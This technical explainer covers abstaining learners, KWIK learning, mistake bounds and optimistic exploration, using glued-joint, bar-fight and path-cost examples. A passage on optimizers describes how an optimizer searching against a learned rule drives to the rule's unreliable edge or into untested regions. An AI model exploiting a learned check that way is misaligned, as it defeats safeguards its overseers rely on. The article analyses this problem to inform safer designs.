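# Learners that say "I don't know" and concepts drawn to exclude edge cases

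## Why a learner might need to say "I don't know"

In machine learning, a learned program abstains when it declines to answer. Researchers write this output as ⊥ and read it as "I don't know". Most classifiers can't abstain, so a program trained to sort photographs into cats and dogs will label a photograph of a toaster as one or the other. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, trace the idea of letting classifiers abstain to two papers by C. K. Chow, from 1957 and 1970, on when a classifier should reject an input and how the rejection rate trades off against the error rate.

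A related proposal from AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, is to give a system a conservative concept of its goal. This is a fairly simple rule that covers the known good examples and accepts as little else as possible. Both this proposal and saying "I don't know" require a learner that can tell when its evidence is insufficient. The theory is well developed for simple problems, but it is much less clear what happens in a rich environment, where the learner may be unable to represent the true answer at all.

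### A threshold on a line

In classification from examples, a learner receives inputs with their correct labels and must produce a rule that labels new inputs. Suppose an engineer wants to predict whether a glued joint will hold at a given temperature, where temperature is scaled from 0 to 1. In four tests, the joint held at 0.2 and 0.35 and failed at 0.7 and 0.9. The engineer assumes that the joint starts to fail at some temperature a, so the rule has the form h(x) = 1 ("holds") if x < a, and 0 ("fails") otherwise. Each value of a gives one rule. The set of all these rules is the hypothesis class, and the learner assumes that the true rule belongs to it.

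Only thresholds above 0.35 and no higher than 0.7 agree with all four labels. These thresholds make up the version space. They all give the same predictions for temperatures up to 0.35 and from 0.7 upwards, but they disagree in the gap between. At 0.5, for example, a threshold of 0.4 predicts failure and a threshold of 0.6 predicts that the joint holds. An ordinary learner picks one of these thresholds anyway, perhaps the midpoint, 0.525. A learner that can abstain may answer outside the gap and output ⊥ inside it. A fifth test at 0.5 would shrink the gap whatever its result.

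All this assumes that the true rule is a threshold. Learning theorists call the problem realizable when the true rule is in the hypothesis class, and agnostic when it need not be. If the true rule is outside the class, the hypotheses that fit the data can all agree on a wrong answer. Suppose the glue also turns brittle in the cold and cracks below 0.1. No threshold is then correct, though some still fit all four tests. At 0.05 every surviving threshold predicts that the joint holds, so a learner that abstains only when they disagree will wrongly predict that it holds.

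A test at 0.05 would expose the error, because no threshold fits a failure there, but the learner had no reason to ask for that test. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, point out that an empty version space means the true rule lies outside the class. Agnostic learning theory lowers the target, so the learner only has to do nearly as well as the best rule in the class, however bad that rule is. If temperatures are spread evenly and joints also fail from 0.4 upwards, the best threshold misclassifies a tenth of all inputs, and a learner that matches it counts as successful.

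### Random inputs and hostile ones

How much the gap matters depends on where the inputs come from. The standard model for random inputs is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) defines it for inputs that come independently from one fixed distribution, unknown to the learner, and are labelled by the true rule. The learner's error is the probability that its rule mislabels a new input from the same distribution. PAC learning requires an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for every distribution and every possible true rule in the class.

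The number of examples needed to learn a threshold can be calculated from two stretches of inputs, one just below the true threshold and one just above it, each containing a random input with probability ε. If the sample has at least one point in each stretch, the gap between the nearest sampled points on either side of the true threshold lies within the two stretches. Any threshold in that gap has error at most ε, since it misclassifies only inputs between itself and the true threshold. The chance that m random inputs all miss a given stretch is (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that they miss either stretch is therefore at most 2e^(−εm), which falls to δ once m reaches ln(2/δ)/ε. For 1% error with 99% confidence, 530 random inputs are enough. On the same sample, a learner that abstained throughout the gap would abstain on at most 2% of inputs and make no errors.

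The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, extends this reasoning to other classes. A class shatters a set of points if its rules can label those points in every possible way, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Thresholds shatter any single point but no pair, because no threshold lets the joint fail at one temperature and hold at a hotter one. Their VC dimension is therefore 1. Intervals have VC dimension 2, and linear classifiers in n dimensions have n + 1. The number of examples that PAC learning needs grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension, and PAC learning is impossible when the dimension is infinite. This is because learning the labels of half a shattered set doesn't rule out any labeling of the other half.

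The mistake-bound model assumes no distribution over the inputs. Inputs arrive one at a time, and the learner predicts each label before seeing the true one. An adversary may choose each input based on everything the learner has already done. The learner is judged by the largest number of mistakes the adversary can force. Gourdeau notes that the adversary need not fix a true rule in advance, as long as some rule in the class fits all the labels given so far.

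This adversary can make every prediction wrong when the learner is learning a threshold. It starts at 0.5. If the learner predicts that the joint holds, the adversary replies that it failed and moves to 0.25; if the learner predicts failure, the adversary replies that it held and moves to 0.75. It keeps halving the remaining range in this way. Some threshold always fits all the replies, and on a continuous line the halving never has to stop.

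The Littlestone dimension measures how many mistakes an adversary can force. The adversary's plan is a binary tree with an input at each node and one branch for each label. If every path from the root to a leaf has a rule in the class that fits its labels, the adversary can force a mistake at every level. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree of this kind. Nick Littlestone proved in 1988 that it equals the best possible mistake bound. His optimal learner splits the version space by the label each rule gives the new input, then predicts the label whose group has the larger Littlestone dimension.

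Thresholds on a continuous line have VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension. A class is learnable from random inputs exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and from adversarial inputs exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) uses thresholds to illustrate the gap between these two settings.

Rounding the threshold to one of c possible values limits how many mistakes a learner must make. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) gives the best mistake bound as log₂ c, rounded down, which binary search achieves. For a million possible thresholds, the bound is 19 mistakes. It is higher for more complicated rules. For a rule made of up to j separate intervals, doubling the number of points on an already fine scale adds exactly 2j mistakes, one for each endpoint.

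It also helps if the learner controls the order of the inputs. In *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning*, Devulapalli and Hanneke (2024) study a learner that works through a finite set of points in any order it likes, and prove that the best mistake bound for classes of VC dimension 1 is 1. With thresholds, for example, the learner can start at the coldest temperature, predict that the joint holds, and move upwards. The first failure is its only mistake, because the joint must also fail at every hotter temperature. An adversary who picks the inputs can force mistakes without limit on the same class.

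A learner that outputs ⊥ throughout the gap makes no mistakes as long as the truth is a threshold, but the adversary can still keep presenting temperatures inside the gap and force a ⊥ each time. KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning forbids wrong answers, limits the number of abstentions, and uses that number to measure how well a learner performs.

### Noisy labels, and data that fit several rules

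A learner may be unsure about 0.5 because the tests so far fit several thresholds. One more test at 0.5 would then remove the doubt. But the glue might also vary from batch to batch, so that half of all joints fail at 0.5. In that case, more tests would help the learner estimate the failure rate more accurately, but it still couldn't predict whether the next joint will fail. Statisticians use "epistemic" for uncertainty that more data can remove and "aleatoric" for uncertainty due to noise.

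The reason for an abstention affects what the learner should do next. If several rules fit the data, another label is worth requesting because it shrinks the version space. But a learner that treats noise in the labels as a lack of data may keep requesting them indefinitely. Noise can also remove the true rule from the version space. Suppose the true threshold is 0.4 and one badly glued joint fails at 0.38. A learner that assumes this label is correct deletes every threshold above 0.38, including the true one, and from then on confidently predicts failure at 0.39.

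Work on the "reject option", another name for abstention, makes a slightly different main distinction. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for regions where the model cannot recover the relation between input and label, from novelty rejection, for inputs too unlike the training data. The paper counts both noise and a true rule outside the hypothesis class as ambiguity, because more data will fix neither. Novelty covers rare inputs and distribution shift, where the inputs in use differ from those in training.

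The brittle joint does not fit neatly into this scheme. The problem comes from a hypothesis class that is too small, which Hendrickx and colleagues would classify as ambiguity. But the damage occurs at temperatures nobody tested, so a novelty check might flag 0.05 when a check for disagreement among thresholds would not. The novelty check, though, needs its own assumption about how far from the data is too far.

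Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues use a technique called conformal prediction to separate the two kinds of rejection automatically. The technique pairs the new input with each possible label in turn and computes what share of all the examples are at least as unusual as that pair. It keeps the labels for which this share exceeds a chosen level ε. With two possible labels, a set containing both signals ambiguity, an empty set signals novelty, and only a set with exactly one label counts as an answer. The method guarantees that the set misses the true label with probability at most ε, provided the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Distribution shift, which is one of the things novelty rejection is supposed to catch, breaks that condition.

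### Judging inputs and limiting an optimizer

In most applications of abstention, the inputs come from outside the system. For example, a hospital sends a scan, and the classifier either labels it or passes it on. The alignment proposal instead uses abstention to limit what can be produced by an optimizer, which is any process that searches many options for the one that scores highest on an objective. This is harder because the optimizer selects the classifier's inputs.

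The glued joint shows how much more often a rule can fail when an optimizer chooses its inputs. Suppose the true threshold is 0.4 and the learner has settled on 0.525, the midpoint of its gap. The learner errs only between 0.4 and 0.525, which is one input in eight if temperatures are spread evenly over the scale. Now suppose an optimizer sets the temperature of a machine that runs faster when it is hotter, and the only restriction is that the learned rule must predict that the joint holds. The optimizer picks the hottest temperature the rule accepts, just under 0.525, and the joint fails every time. The rule is the same in both cases, but the optimizer goes to the edge of the accepted set (everything the rule classifies as positive), where the learner was guessing.

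Abstention fixes this case. If ⊥ counts as a refusal, the optimizer can go no higher than 0.35, a temperature at which a joint has actually held. But abstention doesn't help if the optimizer instead looks for the coldest acceptable temperature, to save energy. It then chooses 0, where every threshold in the version space predicts that the joint will hold, but the glue is brittle and cracks. The optimizer lands in this brittle region on every run, whereas evenly spread inputs would land there one time in ten.

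A PAC guarantee does not help when an optimizer searches against a learned rule, because it limits errors only on inputs from the training distribution, and the optimizer's choices do not come from that distribution. The adversary in the mistake-bound model is a closer match, although an optimizer seeks out inputs that cause errors only as far as its objective leads it to. Li and colleagues designed KWIK learning for problems in which the inputs depend on the learner's own behaviour, as when a program explores its surroundings and its choices determine what it sees next. An optimizer searching against a learned rule is plausibly an extreme case of this dependence.

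Both uses require either someone to answer after the learner outputs ⊥ or a safe default. Hendrickx and colleagues have in mind a human expert who takes over the doubtful cases, which saves time only if those cases are few. In KWIK learning, the learner also observes the correct label, or a noisy version of it, after each ⊥, so it learns something from every abstention, whereas a classifier that merely rejects an input may never find out the answer. For the glued joint, the obvious default is to leave the machine switched off. A car travelling at speed in heavy traffic has no such option, since stopping dead is itself dangerous, and a human may not answer in time.

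## KWIK learning: answer correctly or ask

KWIK learning treats the exchange between a learner that abstains and a source of labels as a formal game. Li and colleagues noticed that the exploring programs with proven limits on their learning time all tracked which parts of their environment they had already learned accurately. The researchers isolated this ability and looked for the kinds of rules that a learner can acquire this way.

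### The rules of the game

Before a run starts, the learner and the environment both receive the hypothesis class H and two numbers, ε and δ. The environment picks a true rule h* from H and hides it from the learner. It then presents inputs one at a time, chosen adversarially. For each input x, the learner outputs either a prediction or ⊥, which means "I don't know."

A prediction must lie within ε of the true value, h*(x). A single prediction outside that range makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of a failed run must be at most δ. The learner receives feedback only when it outputs ⊥. It then observes the true value or, in the noisy versions of the game, a random label whose average is the true value.

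The learner may output ⊥ at most B(ε, δ) times over the whole run, a limit called the KWIK bound. Without it, a learner could satisfy the accuracy rule by abstaining forever. Ideally the bound is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that describe H, so that it doesn't grow exponentially as the problem gets larger or the accuracy requirement gets stricter.

Li and colleagues want the bound on how often the learner asks to hold even if the true rule lies outside the hypothesis class H, although the predictions may then be wrong. A learner with the wrong class must therefore eventually stop asking and give answers. A designer worried about safety might prefer a learner that keeps asking when nothing in its class fits.

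Replacing every ⊥ with a guess turns a KWIK learner into a mistake-bound learner with the same bound, since it can make a mistake only where it would have abstained. The reverse conversion doesn't work in general, and for some classes the KWIK bound is exponentially larger than the mistake bound.

### Finding the cheapest path

Li and colleagues introduce the idea with an agent that repeatedly travels through a small graph and tries to keep its costs as low as possible. Each edge carries a vector of three numbers, each 0 or 1, which the agent can see. The cost of crossing an edge is the dot product of its vector with a weight vector w = [1, 2, 0], which the agent doesn't know. For example, an edge marked [0, 1, 1] costs 0×1 + 1×2 + 1×0 = 2. The agent observes the cost of each edge it crosses.

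There are three paths. Each has four edges marked [1, 1, 1], and they differ in their remaining edges.

| Path | Remaining edges | True cost | Cost if w were [1, 1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | [0, 0, 1] and [0, 0, 1] | 12 | 14 |
| Middle | [1, 0, 0] | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | [0, 1, 1] and [0, 0, 0] | 14 | 14 |

On its first trip the agent takes the middle path because it has the fewest edges. It observes that [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and [1, 0, 0] costs 1. An ordinary regression program then fits weights to these observations, and [1, 1, 1] matches them perfectly. With these weights the middle path has the lowest predicted cost, so the agent takes it again, observes the same costs and has no reason to revise its weights. It keeps taking this path, which costs 13 per trip, and never tries the one that costs 12.

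A KWIK agent doesn't settle on one weight vector. For each edge, it works out whether the costs it has observed determine the cost of that edge. The vector [0, 1, 1] equals [1, 1, 1] − [1, 0, 0], so crossing it must cost 3 − 1 = 2, whatever w is. The edge [0, 0, 0] must cost nothing. The agent therefore knows that the bottom path costs 14 and can rule it out without ever taking it. (The paper once prints 15 for this path, but its own arithmetic gives 14.)

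No combination of the observed vectors gives [0, 0, 1], so its cost could be anything, and the learner outputs ⊥. The agent assumes for now that this cost is zero, which gives the top path the lowest estimated total, 12. It tries that path and finds that the two edges do have zero cost. It has now observed three independent vectors, enough to solve for w, and takes the top path from then on.

With vectors of length d, such an agent fails to take a cheapest path at most d times. On every trip, it either takes a cheapest path or observes a vector whose cost the earlier observations didn't determine, and it can make at most d such observations. This argument requires the provisional cost to be no higher than the real one, so zero works if no edge has a negative cost.

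### Memorization and enumeration

The simplest KWIK learner memorizes. It outputs ⊥ the first time it receives an input, stores the label and repeats it whenever the input recurs. Its KWIK bound is |X|, the number of possible inputs. It assumes only that the labels are free of noise, so the true rule can't lie outside its class, but it never predicts a label for an input it hasn't seen.

The enumeration algorithm generalizes to new inputs and works for any finite class H with noise-free labels. For each input, it computes the prediction of every hypothesis in the version space. If the predictions agree, it outputs the shared prediction. If they don't, it outputs ⊥, observes the label and deletes every hypothesis that predicted a different label.

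Its KWIK bound is |H| − 1. The learner abstains only when at least two hypotheses in the version space make different predictions. The label can match only one of those predictions, so the learner deletes at least one hypothesis after each abstention. It never deletes the true rule, which always predicts the label correctly. After |H| − 1 abstentions, only the true rule can be left, so the learner cannot abstain again. Its answers are always correct because it answers only when all the remaining hypotheses agree, and the true rule is one of them.

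Li and colleagues illustrate the enumeration algorithm with a bar that has n regular patrons. One patron, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner sees who is in the bar and must predict whether a fight will break out, without knowing who has which role. There are 2ⁿ possible groups of patrons, so memorization might take 2ⁿ abstentions. There are only n(n − 1) ways to assign the two roles, so enumeration needs at most n(n − 1) − 1 abstentions. With 20 patrons, the two bounds are 1,048,576 and 379.

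Suppose the bar has just three patrons, Ann, Bob and Cal, which makes six hypotheses. On the first night Ann and Bob come in. The two hypotheses in which Cal is the peacemaker predict a fight, and the other four predict a quiet night. The learner outputs ⊥ and observes a fight, so only those two hypotheses remain. On the second night Ann and Cal come in. The learner has never seen this pair, but both remaining hypotheses predict a quiet night, so it answers. On the third night Ann is alone. The two hypotheses now disagree, so the learner outputs ⊥ again, and the outcome shows whether Ann or Bob is the instigator.

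This learner can keep making mistakes if its hypothesis class is too small. Suppose Ann and Bob both start fights. The learner observes a fight on the first night and another on the third, and concludes that Ann is the only instigator. When Bob comes in alone, it predicts a quiet night. It never discovers the mistake, because it observes a label only after outputting ⊥, and it no longer does so.

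An empty version space would show that the true rule is outside the class, but this never happens when there are only two possible labels. The learner asks only when some of its hypotheses predict a fight and others predict a quiet night, so at least one hypothesis survives either outcome.

An infinite class can also have a small KWIK bound. In another example from Li and colleagues, the inputs are points in the plane, and the true rule gives each input's distance from an unknown point c. The first label places c on a circle around the first input. The second places it on a circle around the second input, and the two circles usually cross at two points. The learner can't yet tell which of these is c, but it can already answer for any input on the line through its first two inputs, because every point on that line is equally far from both candidates. The first input off the line leads to a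 third ⊥, which is always the last. If no such input arrives, the learner can answer every later input without locating c.

### Noisy labels

When labels are noisy, one observation is no longer enough to determine an answer. The simplest case is a biased coin, where the learner has to predict the probability of heads to within ε. It outputs ⊥ for each of the first T tosses, then gives the share of heads it has observed. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average strays from its expected value, this share is off by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2Tε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for T gives the KWIK bound, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 185 tosses. Halving ε raises it to 738, while dividing δ by ten raises it only to 300.

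Noise can make a learner ask questions endlessly. The coin learner avoids this because it only has to predict a rate, not the next toss, and it stops asking once it knows that rate accurately enough.

Noise adds more abstentions when the learner must estimate several weights at once. Without noise, a linear rule with d weights needs at most d abstentions, as in the navigation example. Li and colleagues describe a noisy version, developed by Strehl and Littman, with a bound of about d³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. For ten weights and ε = 0.1, the bound rises from ten abstentions to roughly ten million.

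*Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (Walsh, Szita and colleagues, 2012) gives a simpler algorithm. Its stated bound grows roughly as d/ε⁴, though its setting differs slightly from the earlier one. The algorithm maintains the matrix Q = (I + Σxᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix and the xᵢ are the inputs on which the learner has abstained so far. For a new input x, the length of the vector Qx measures how poorly those earlier inputs cover x. It equals the length of x when x points in an entirely new direction and shrinks towards zero as similar inputs accumulate. The learner predicts if this length is below a threshold α and outputs ⊥ otherwise.

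If the same input of length 1 keeps arriving, the length of Qx after t labels is 1/(1 + t). With α = 0.1, the learner abstains ten times and then starts to answer. But in the navigation example, the length of Qx for the edge [0, 0, 1] never falls below 0.7, however often the agent walks the middle path, because part of that vector lies in a direction that the vectors on the middle path don't cover.

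Walsh and colleagues bound the number of abstentions by tracking the trace of Q, the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace starts at d and stays positive, and each abstention lowers it by at least α²/2, so there are fewer than 2d/α² abstentions. The accuracy requirement forces α down to roughly ε², which gives the ε⁴ in the bound.

The learner decides whether to abstain without using the labels, because Q depends only on the inputs. Given the same inputs, it makes the same decision whether the thousand labels it has seen fit a straight line exactly or lie nowhere near one. Its guarantee assumes that the true rule is linear, but the algorithm never checks this.

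### Combining learners

A designer who doesn't know which of k classes contains the true rule can run a KWIK learner for each class side by side. The union algorithm, which assumes noise-free labels, passes every input to all k learners. If any learner abstains or any two disagree, the algorithm outputs ⊥. It then gives the true label to the learners that abstained and removes any that predicted a different label.

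Every ⊥ either uses up one of some learner's own abstentions or removes at least one learner, and the true class's learner always stays in. The KWIK bound is therefore the sum of the separate bounds plus k − 1. (The paper's formula has the sign of k − 1 reversed, but its proof gives this version.)

Li and colleagues give an example with two classes, one where the true rule is the distance from x to an unknown point on a line, and one where it is a straight-line function of x. Each class has a KWIK bound of 2, so their union has a bound of 5. The first two inputs, 2 and 8, have the labels 2 and 4. These labels fix the unknown point at 4 for the first learner and the function at x/3 + 4/3 for the second. For the input 1, the first learner predicts 3 and the second predicts 5/3, so the algorithm outputs ⊥ again. The label is 3, which eliminates the straight line, and the algorithm doesn't need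 to output ⊥ after that.

With noisy labels, one bad prediction doesn't prove a learner wrong. A second version of the union algorithm therefore adds up each learner's squared errors on the inputs where the learners clearly disagree, and drops a learner only when the totals differ by too much to be chance. In both versions, widening the hypothesis class raises the number of "I don't know" answers only modestly, since the total is roughly the sum of what the separate learners need. But someone still has to list the classes, and the guarantee fails if none of them contains the true rule.

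Learners can also split a problem's inputs among themselves. Their bounds again add up, but each of the k learners must succeed with probability 1 − δ/k to keep the chance of any failure below δ.

This kind of division is useful in reinforcement learning, where a program, called an agent, learns from rewards how to act. The usual model is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probability of moving to each new state depends only on the current state and the action. With n states and m actions there are n²m such probabilities, and the agent can learn each one as it would learn the bias of a coin.

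A process with ten states and four actions has 400 probabilities to learn. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, each one needs 485 observations, compared with 185 for a single probability, because the 400 estimates share the permitted chance of failure. Each move provides one observation for all ten probabilities that belong to its state and action, so the agent needs 485 moves for each of the 40 state-action pairs, or 19,400 in total.

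In a richer environment where 20 yes-or-no features describe the state, there are about a million states, and the same calculation gives almost seven billion moves. If the agent knows that each feature depends on only three features of the previous state and on the action, it has only 20 × 8 × 4 = 640 coins to learn. When the agent doesn't know which features matter, Li and colleagues treat each possible pattern of dependence as a separate hypothesis class and use the noisy union algorithm to choose among them. The learner can handle a rich environment only because it assumes a simple structure, and its answers are reliable only if the environment has that structure.

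### From abstention to exploration

An agent in a Markov decision process must decide how much to explore. If it always repeats the best actions it knows, it may get stuck like the navigation agent on the middle path. R-max, an algorithm that Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, solves this problem by being optimistic about everything it hasn't learned.

R-max can use any KWIK learner. For each pair of state and action, the learner either predicts what will happen or outputs ⊥. The agent then builds a model of the environment that follows these predictions for known pairs and gives every unknown pair the highest possible reward. It finds the best plan for this model, takes the first step, updates the learner if it has observed something new, and plans again.

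If the plan keeps to known combinations, its predicted value is accurate, and no other plan can be much better in reality because the model can only overestimate the value of unknown combinations. Otherwise, the plan has a fair chance of reaching an unknown combination and using up one of the learner's limited number of abstentions. The agent can therefore act badly only a limited number of times. Walsh and colleagues state that, for KWIK learners in general, the number of suboptimal actions is with high probability at most polynomial in the parameters of the model the agent is learning.

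Brunskill, Leffler and colleagues (2009), in *Provably Efficient Learning with Typed Parametric Models*, tested an agent of this kind, called CORL, on a standard simulated task named PuddleWorld. The agent crosses a square of width 1 to reach a goal in one corner. Each action moves it 0.05 in one of four directions, with random noise added. The agent loses 1 point per step, except inside two puddles, where it loses 400 times its depth in the puddle. An attempt, or episode, ends at the goal or after 300 actions.

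CORL assumes that an action has the same average effect everywhere on the same type of terrain. PuddleWorld has only one type, so the agent had four effects to learn, and the experimenters counted each as known after 15 tries. CORL learned a good model within its first episode and averaged −19.9 over its first 50. Brunskill and colleagues compared this with published results for two more general methods. Fitted R-max, which makes no such assumption about terrain, averaged about −130 over its first 50 episodes and caught up in the next 50. Least Squares Policy Iteration, which doesn't use R-max's optimism, started at −500 and was still at −80 after 400 episodes.

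CORL had an advantage because it was given the reward function and the other two methods were not. Brunskill and colleagues argue that this information would make no difference to Least Squares Policy Iteration and would speed up Fitted R-max only slightly. CORL was also built on a correct assumption about how movement works, which probably explains most of its lead. The figure of 15 tries came from informal tuning. Their proof requires far more tries, and the number grows with the eighth power of the number of dimensions, so the experiment supports the general approach more than the formal guarantee.

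Walsh and colleagues varied the method of exploration while keeping the assumptions more nearly equal. Their agent traded in a simulated market with six stocks in three sectors and had to learn which holdings paid off. The reward was a sum of separate terms, so linear regression could represent it exactly. They ran six algorithms 20 times each, for 250 steps. The two that combined the new regression method with optimism learned fastest. Regression without exploration took longer, and a learner that stored a separate reward for every state took far longer. Regression with occasional random actions never found the correct model. The agent that didn't explore still learned eventually, so a fitted guess doesn't always trap an agent as it does in the navigation example.

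### Seeking out the unknown or stopping to ask

When the learner outputs ⊥ for an action, R-max gives that action the highest possible value, so the agent heads for whatever it can't predict. A safety system using the same learner would instead treat an unknown action as forbidden, or at least put it off until someone had supplied the answer. *Reliable prediction*, an essay on AI alignment, discusses this cautious use of KWIK learning for a system that predicts how humans would answer questions. The system would output a prediction only when it expected to be reliable, and would otherwise collect a human answer as training data.

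In the navigation example, the two approaches differ only in the cost they provisionally assign to the edge [0, 0, 1]. The top path has two of these edges and otherwise costs 12, so the agent will try it only if it assumes each one costs less than 0.5. An agent that assumes the worst stays on the middle path, which costs 1 more than the best path on every trip. An optimistic agent tries the top path, but if the unknown edge were a rotten bridge, it would find out by walking onto it. An agent that can ask someone what the edge costs finds the best path after a single question, without any risk.

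Optimism makes sense when failures do little harm and the agent can start again. The robot experiment in *CORL* (2012) met both conditions. A small LEGO robot had to cross an area with two surfaces, carpet and rocks set in wax. It gained 1 point for reaching the goal, lost 1 for leaving the area and lost 0.01 for each action. If it left the area, the attempt ended and the robot went back to the start.

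The formal guarantee offers little protection where failures are permanent. As *CORL* states it, the agent follows a nearly optimal policy "from its current state" on all but a limited number of steps. A robot that has driven off a cliff still meets this standard, because every policy is equally good once it is at the bottom. The guarantee also limits only the number of bad steps, not their severity, so a fatal step counts the same as a slightly wasteful one.

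A compromise is to explore only where the agent can undo its actions. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014), a survey of how machines choose what to learn, describes a system by Moldovan and Abbeel that can tell whether an exploratory step is reversible. With this approach, the agent must know something about a step's consequences before taking it, and it is often unsure about those consequences.

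A cautious agent that stops to ask depends on someone else for its labels, whereas R-max gets them by trying things out. If nobody answers, the KWIK bound no longer holds, and the agent may abstain on the same input forever. Walsh, Subramanian and colleagues studied agents that learn from a teacher's demonstrations and linked the conditions for doing so efficiently to both KWIK and mistake-bound learning. With a teacher available, the agent doesn't have to try every unknown action to learn what it does.

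## What KWIK learning costs when its assumptions are relaxed

A KWIK learner must never give a wrong answer, which makes some very simple rules impractically slow to learn. One example from Li and colleagues is the conjunction, a rule that requires some of n yes-or-no features to have particular values and outputs "yes" only when an input meets every requirement. An ordinary online learner starts with all 2n possible requirements. Together they require each feature to be both present and absent, so no input qualifies and the learner predicts "no". Whenever the true label is "yes", it deletes the requirements that the input failed. The first mistake removes n requirements and each later one removes at least one more, so the learner makes at most n + 1 mistakes. A KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) abstentions. With 40 features, the online learner makes at most 41 mistakes, while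 the KWIK learner may abstain about a million times.

*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) uses rules that accept a single input to show the difficulty. Suppose a lock opens for just one 40-bit code. A learner that predicts "it stays shut" until it has seen the right code makes one mistake, on that code, and then knows the rule. A KWIK learner can't rule out any code it hasn't seen, so it outputs ⊥ on each new one. If the adversary saves the right code for last, the learner abstains 2^40 − 1 times, or about 1.1 trillion. A one-code rule is a conjunction that fixes every feature, so conjunctions are at least this hard in the worst case.

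Thresholds on a continuous line have no finite KWIK bound, because a gap always remains between the nearest known examples on either side of the threshold. With a million possible temperature thresholds, the bound is finite but large. An adversary can start at the coldest temperature and move up one step at a time, so that each abstention eliminates only one threshold. This forces 999,999 abstentions, whereas binary search makes at most 19 mistakes.

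### Allowing a few mistakes

Sayedi and colleagues let the learner make up to k mistakes. The learner also sees the true label after every prediction, not only after saying "I don't know".

When one mistake is allowed (k = 1) and the class has |H| rules, the learner counts how many rules in the version space predict each label for each input. If the minority has fewer than √|H| rules, the learner predicts the majority's label. Otherwise it outputs ⊥. Each abstention removes at least √|H| rules, so the learner abstains at most √|H| times before its first mistake. A mistake leaves only the minority, which has fewer than √|H| rules, and the enumeration algorithm can then finish with fewer than √|H| further abstentions. The total is at most 2√|H|. For a million rules, allowing one mistake lowers the limit from 999,999 abstentions to 2,000.

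The same argument, repeated after each mistake, gives at most (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)) abstentions when the learner may make k mistakes.

Sayedi and colleagues compare this with the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg, a person must try every floor from the bottom up. With two eggs and 100 floors, they can drop the first from floor 14, then 27, then 39, shortening each step by one. When it breaks, they use the second egg to check the floors skipped in the last step, for a total of at most 14 drops. The spare egg corresponds to the permitted mistake, and shortening the steps in the same way lowers the limit on the learner's "I don't know" answers from 2√|H| to about √(2|H|).

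Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, found the best possible trade-off between mistakes and abstentions for any class, provided that the labels are free of noise and the learner doesn't randomize. When the surviving rules disagree on an input, their learner works out how many more mistakes and abstentions an adversary could force after each of its three possible outputs, then chooses the output with the lowest number. Li and colleagues had asked whether some "dimension" of a class determines its KWIK bound, and for yes-or-no labels without noise, this number does when k = 0.

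Zhang and Chaudhuri's formula gives the exact worst case for thresholds. The table shows this worst case for a million thresholds, alongside the general limit for any class of a million rules.

| Mistakes allowed | General limit on abstentions | Exact worst case for thresholds (mistakes plus abstentions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 300 | 181 |
| 3 | 126 | 70 |
| 9 | 39 | 20 |

Allowing the learner one mistake gives most of the benefit. But on a continuous line, no fixed number of mistakes helps. If it kept the number of ⊥ answers finite, guessing in place of each ⊥ would give a finite mistake bound, which that class doesn't have.

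The extra feedback is also a drawback, because the learner must find out whenever it answers wrongly. Either someone has to check every answer or the outcome has to be obvious without checking, as it is when a joint breaks. If a human expert has to do the checking, abstention no longer saves the expert much work.

Counting votes takes far too long when the class has 2^40 rules, so Sayedi and colleagues designed faster algorithms for two classes. One is the class of monotone disjunctions, which output "yes" if an input has at least one of the relevant features. For example, a meal causes a reaction if it contains any ingredient the patient is allergic to. The learner sorts the n ingredients into harmful, harmless and unknown. It predicts a reaction if the meal contains a harmful ingredient or at least two unknown ones, and no reaction if every ingredient is harmless. If one ingredient is unknown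 and the rest are harmless, it outputs ⊥.

Each abstention determines whether one ingredient is harmful, and each mistake shows that at least two are harmless. With n ingredients, the learner therefore makes at most n/2 mistakes, and if it makes M mistakes, it abstains at most n − 2M times. For example, a learner that makes ten mistakes with 40 ingredients abstains at most 20 times. An ordinary online learner might make 40 mistakes. A more elaborate version also records pairs of ingredients of which at least one must be harmful. It makes at most n/3 mistakes but may abstain up to 3n/2 − 3M times.

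All these mistakes are false alarms, because the learner predicts "no reaction" only when it has cleared every ingredient. For an allergy, this is the safe kind of mistake. If "yes" meant "safe to use", the same algorithm would make only dangerous mistakes. A limit on the number of mistakes doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

The other class is linear separators with a margin. A linear separator labels inputs by which side of a flat boundary they fall on, and the margin γ is the smallest distance between any input and the true boundary. The class is infinite, so the learner compares volumes of weight vectors instead of counting rules. It does this by randomly sampling weight vectors that still fit the data and checking what share predicts each label. If very few predict one label, the learner predicts the other. Otherwise it outputs ⊥.

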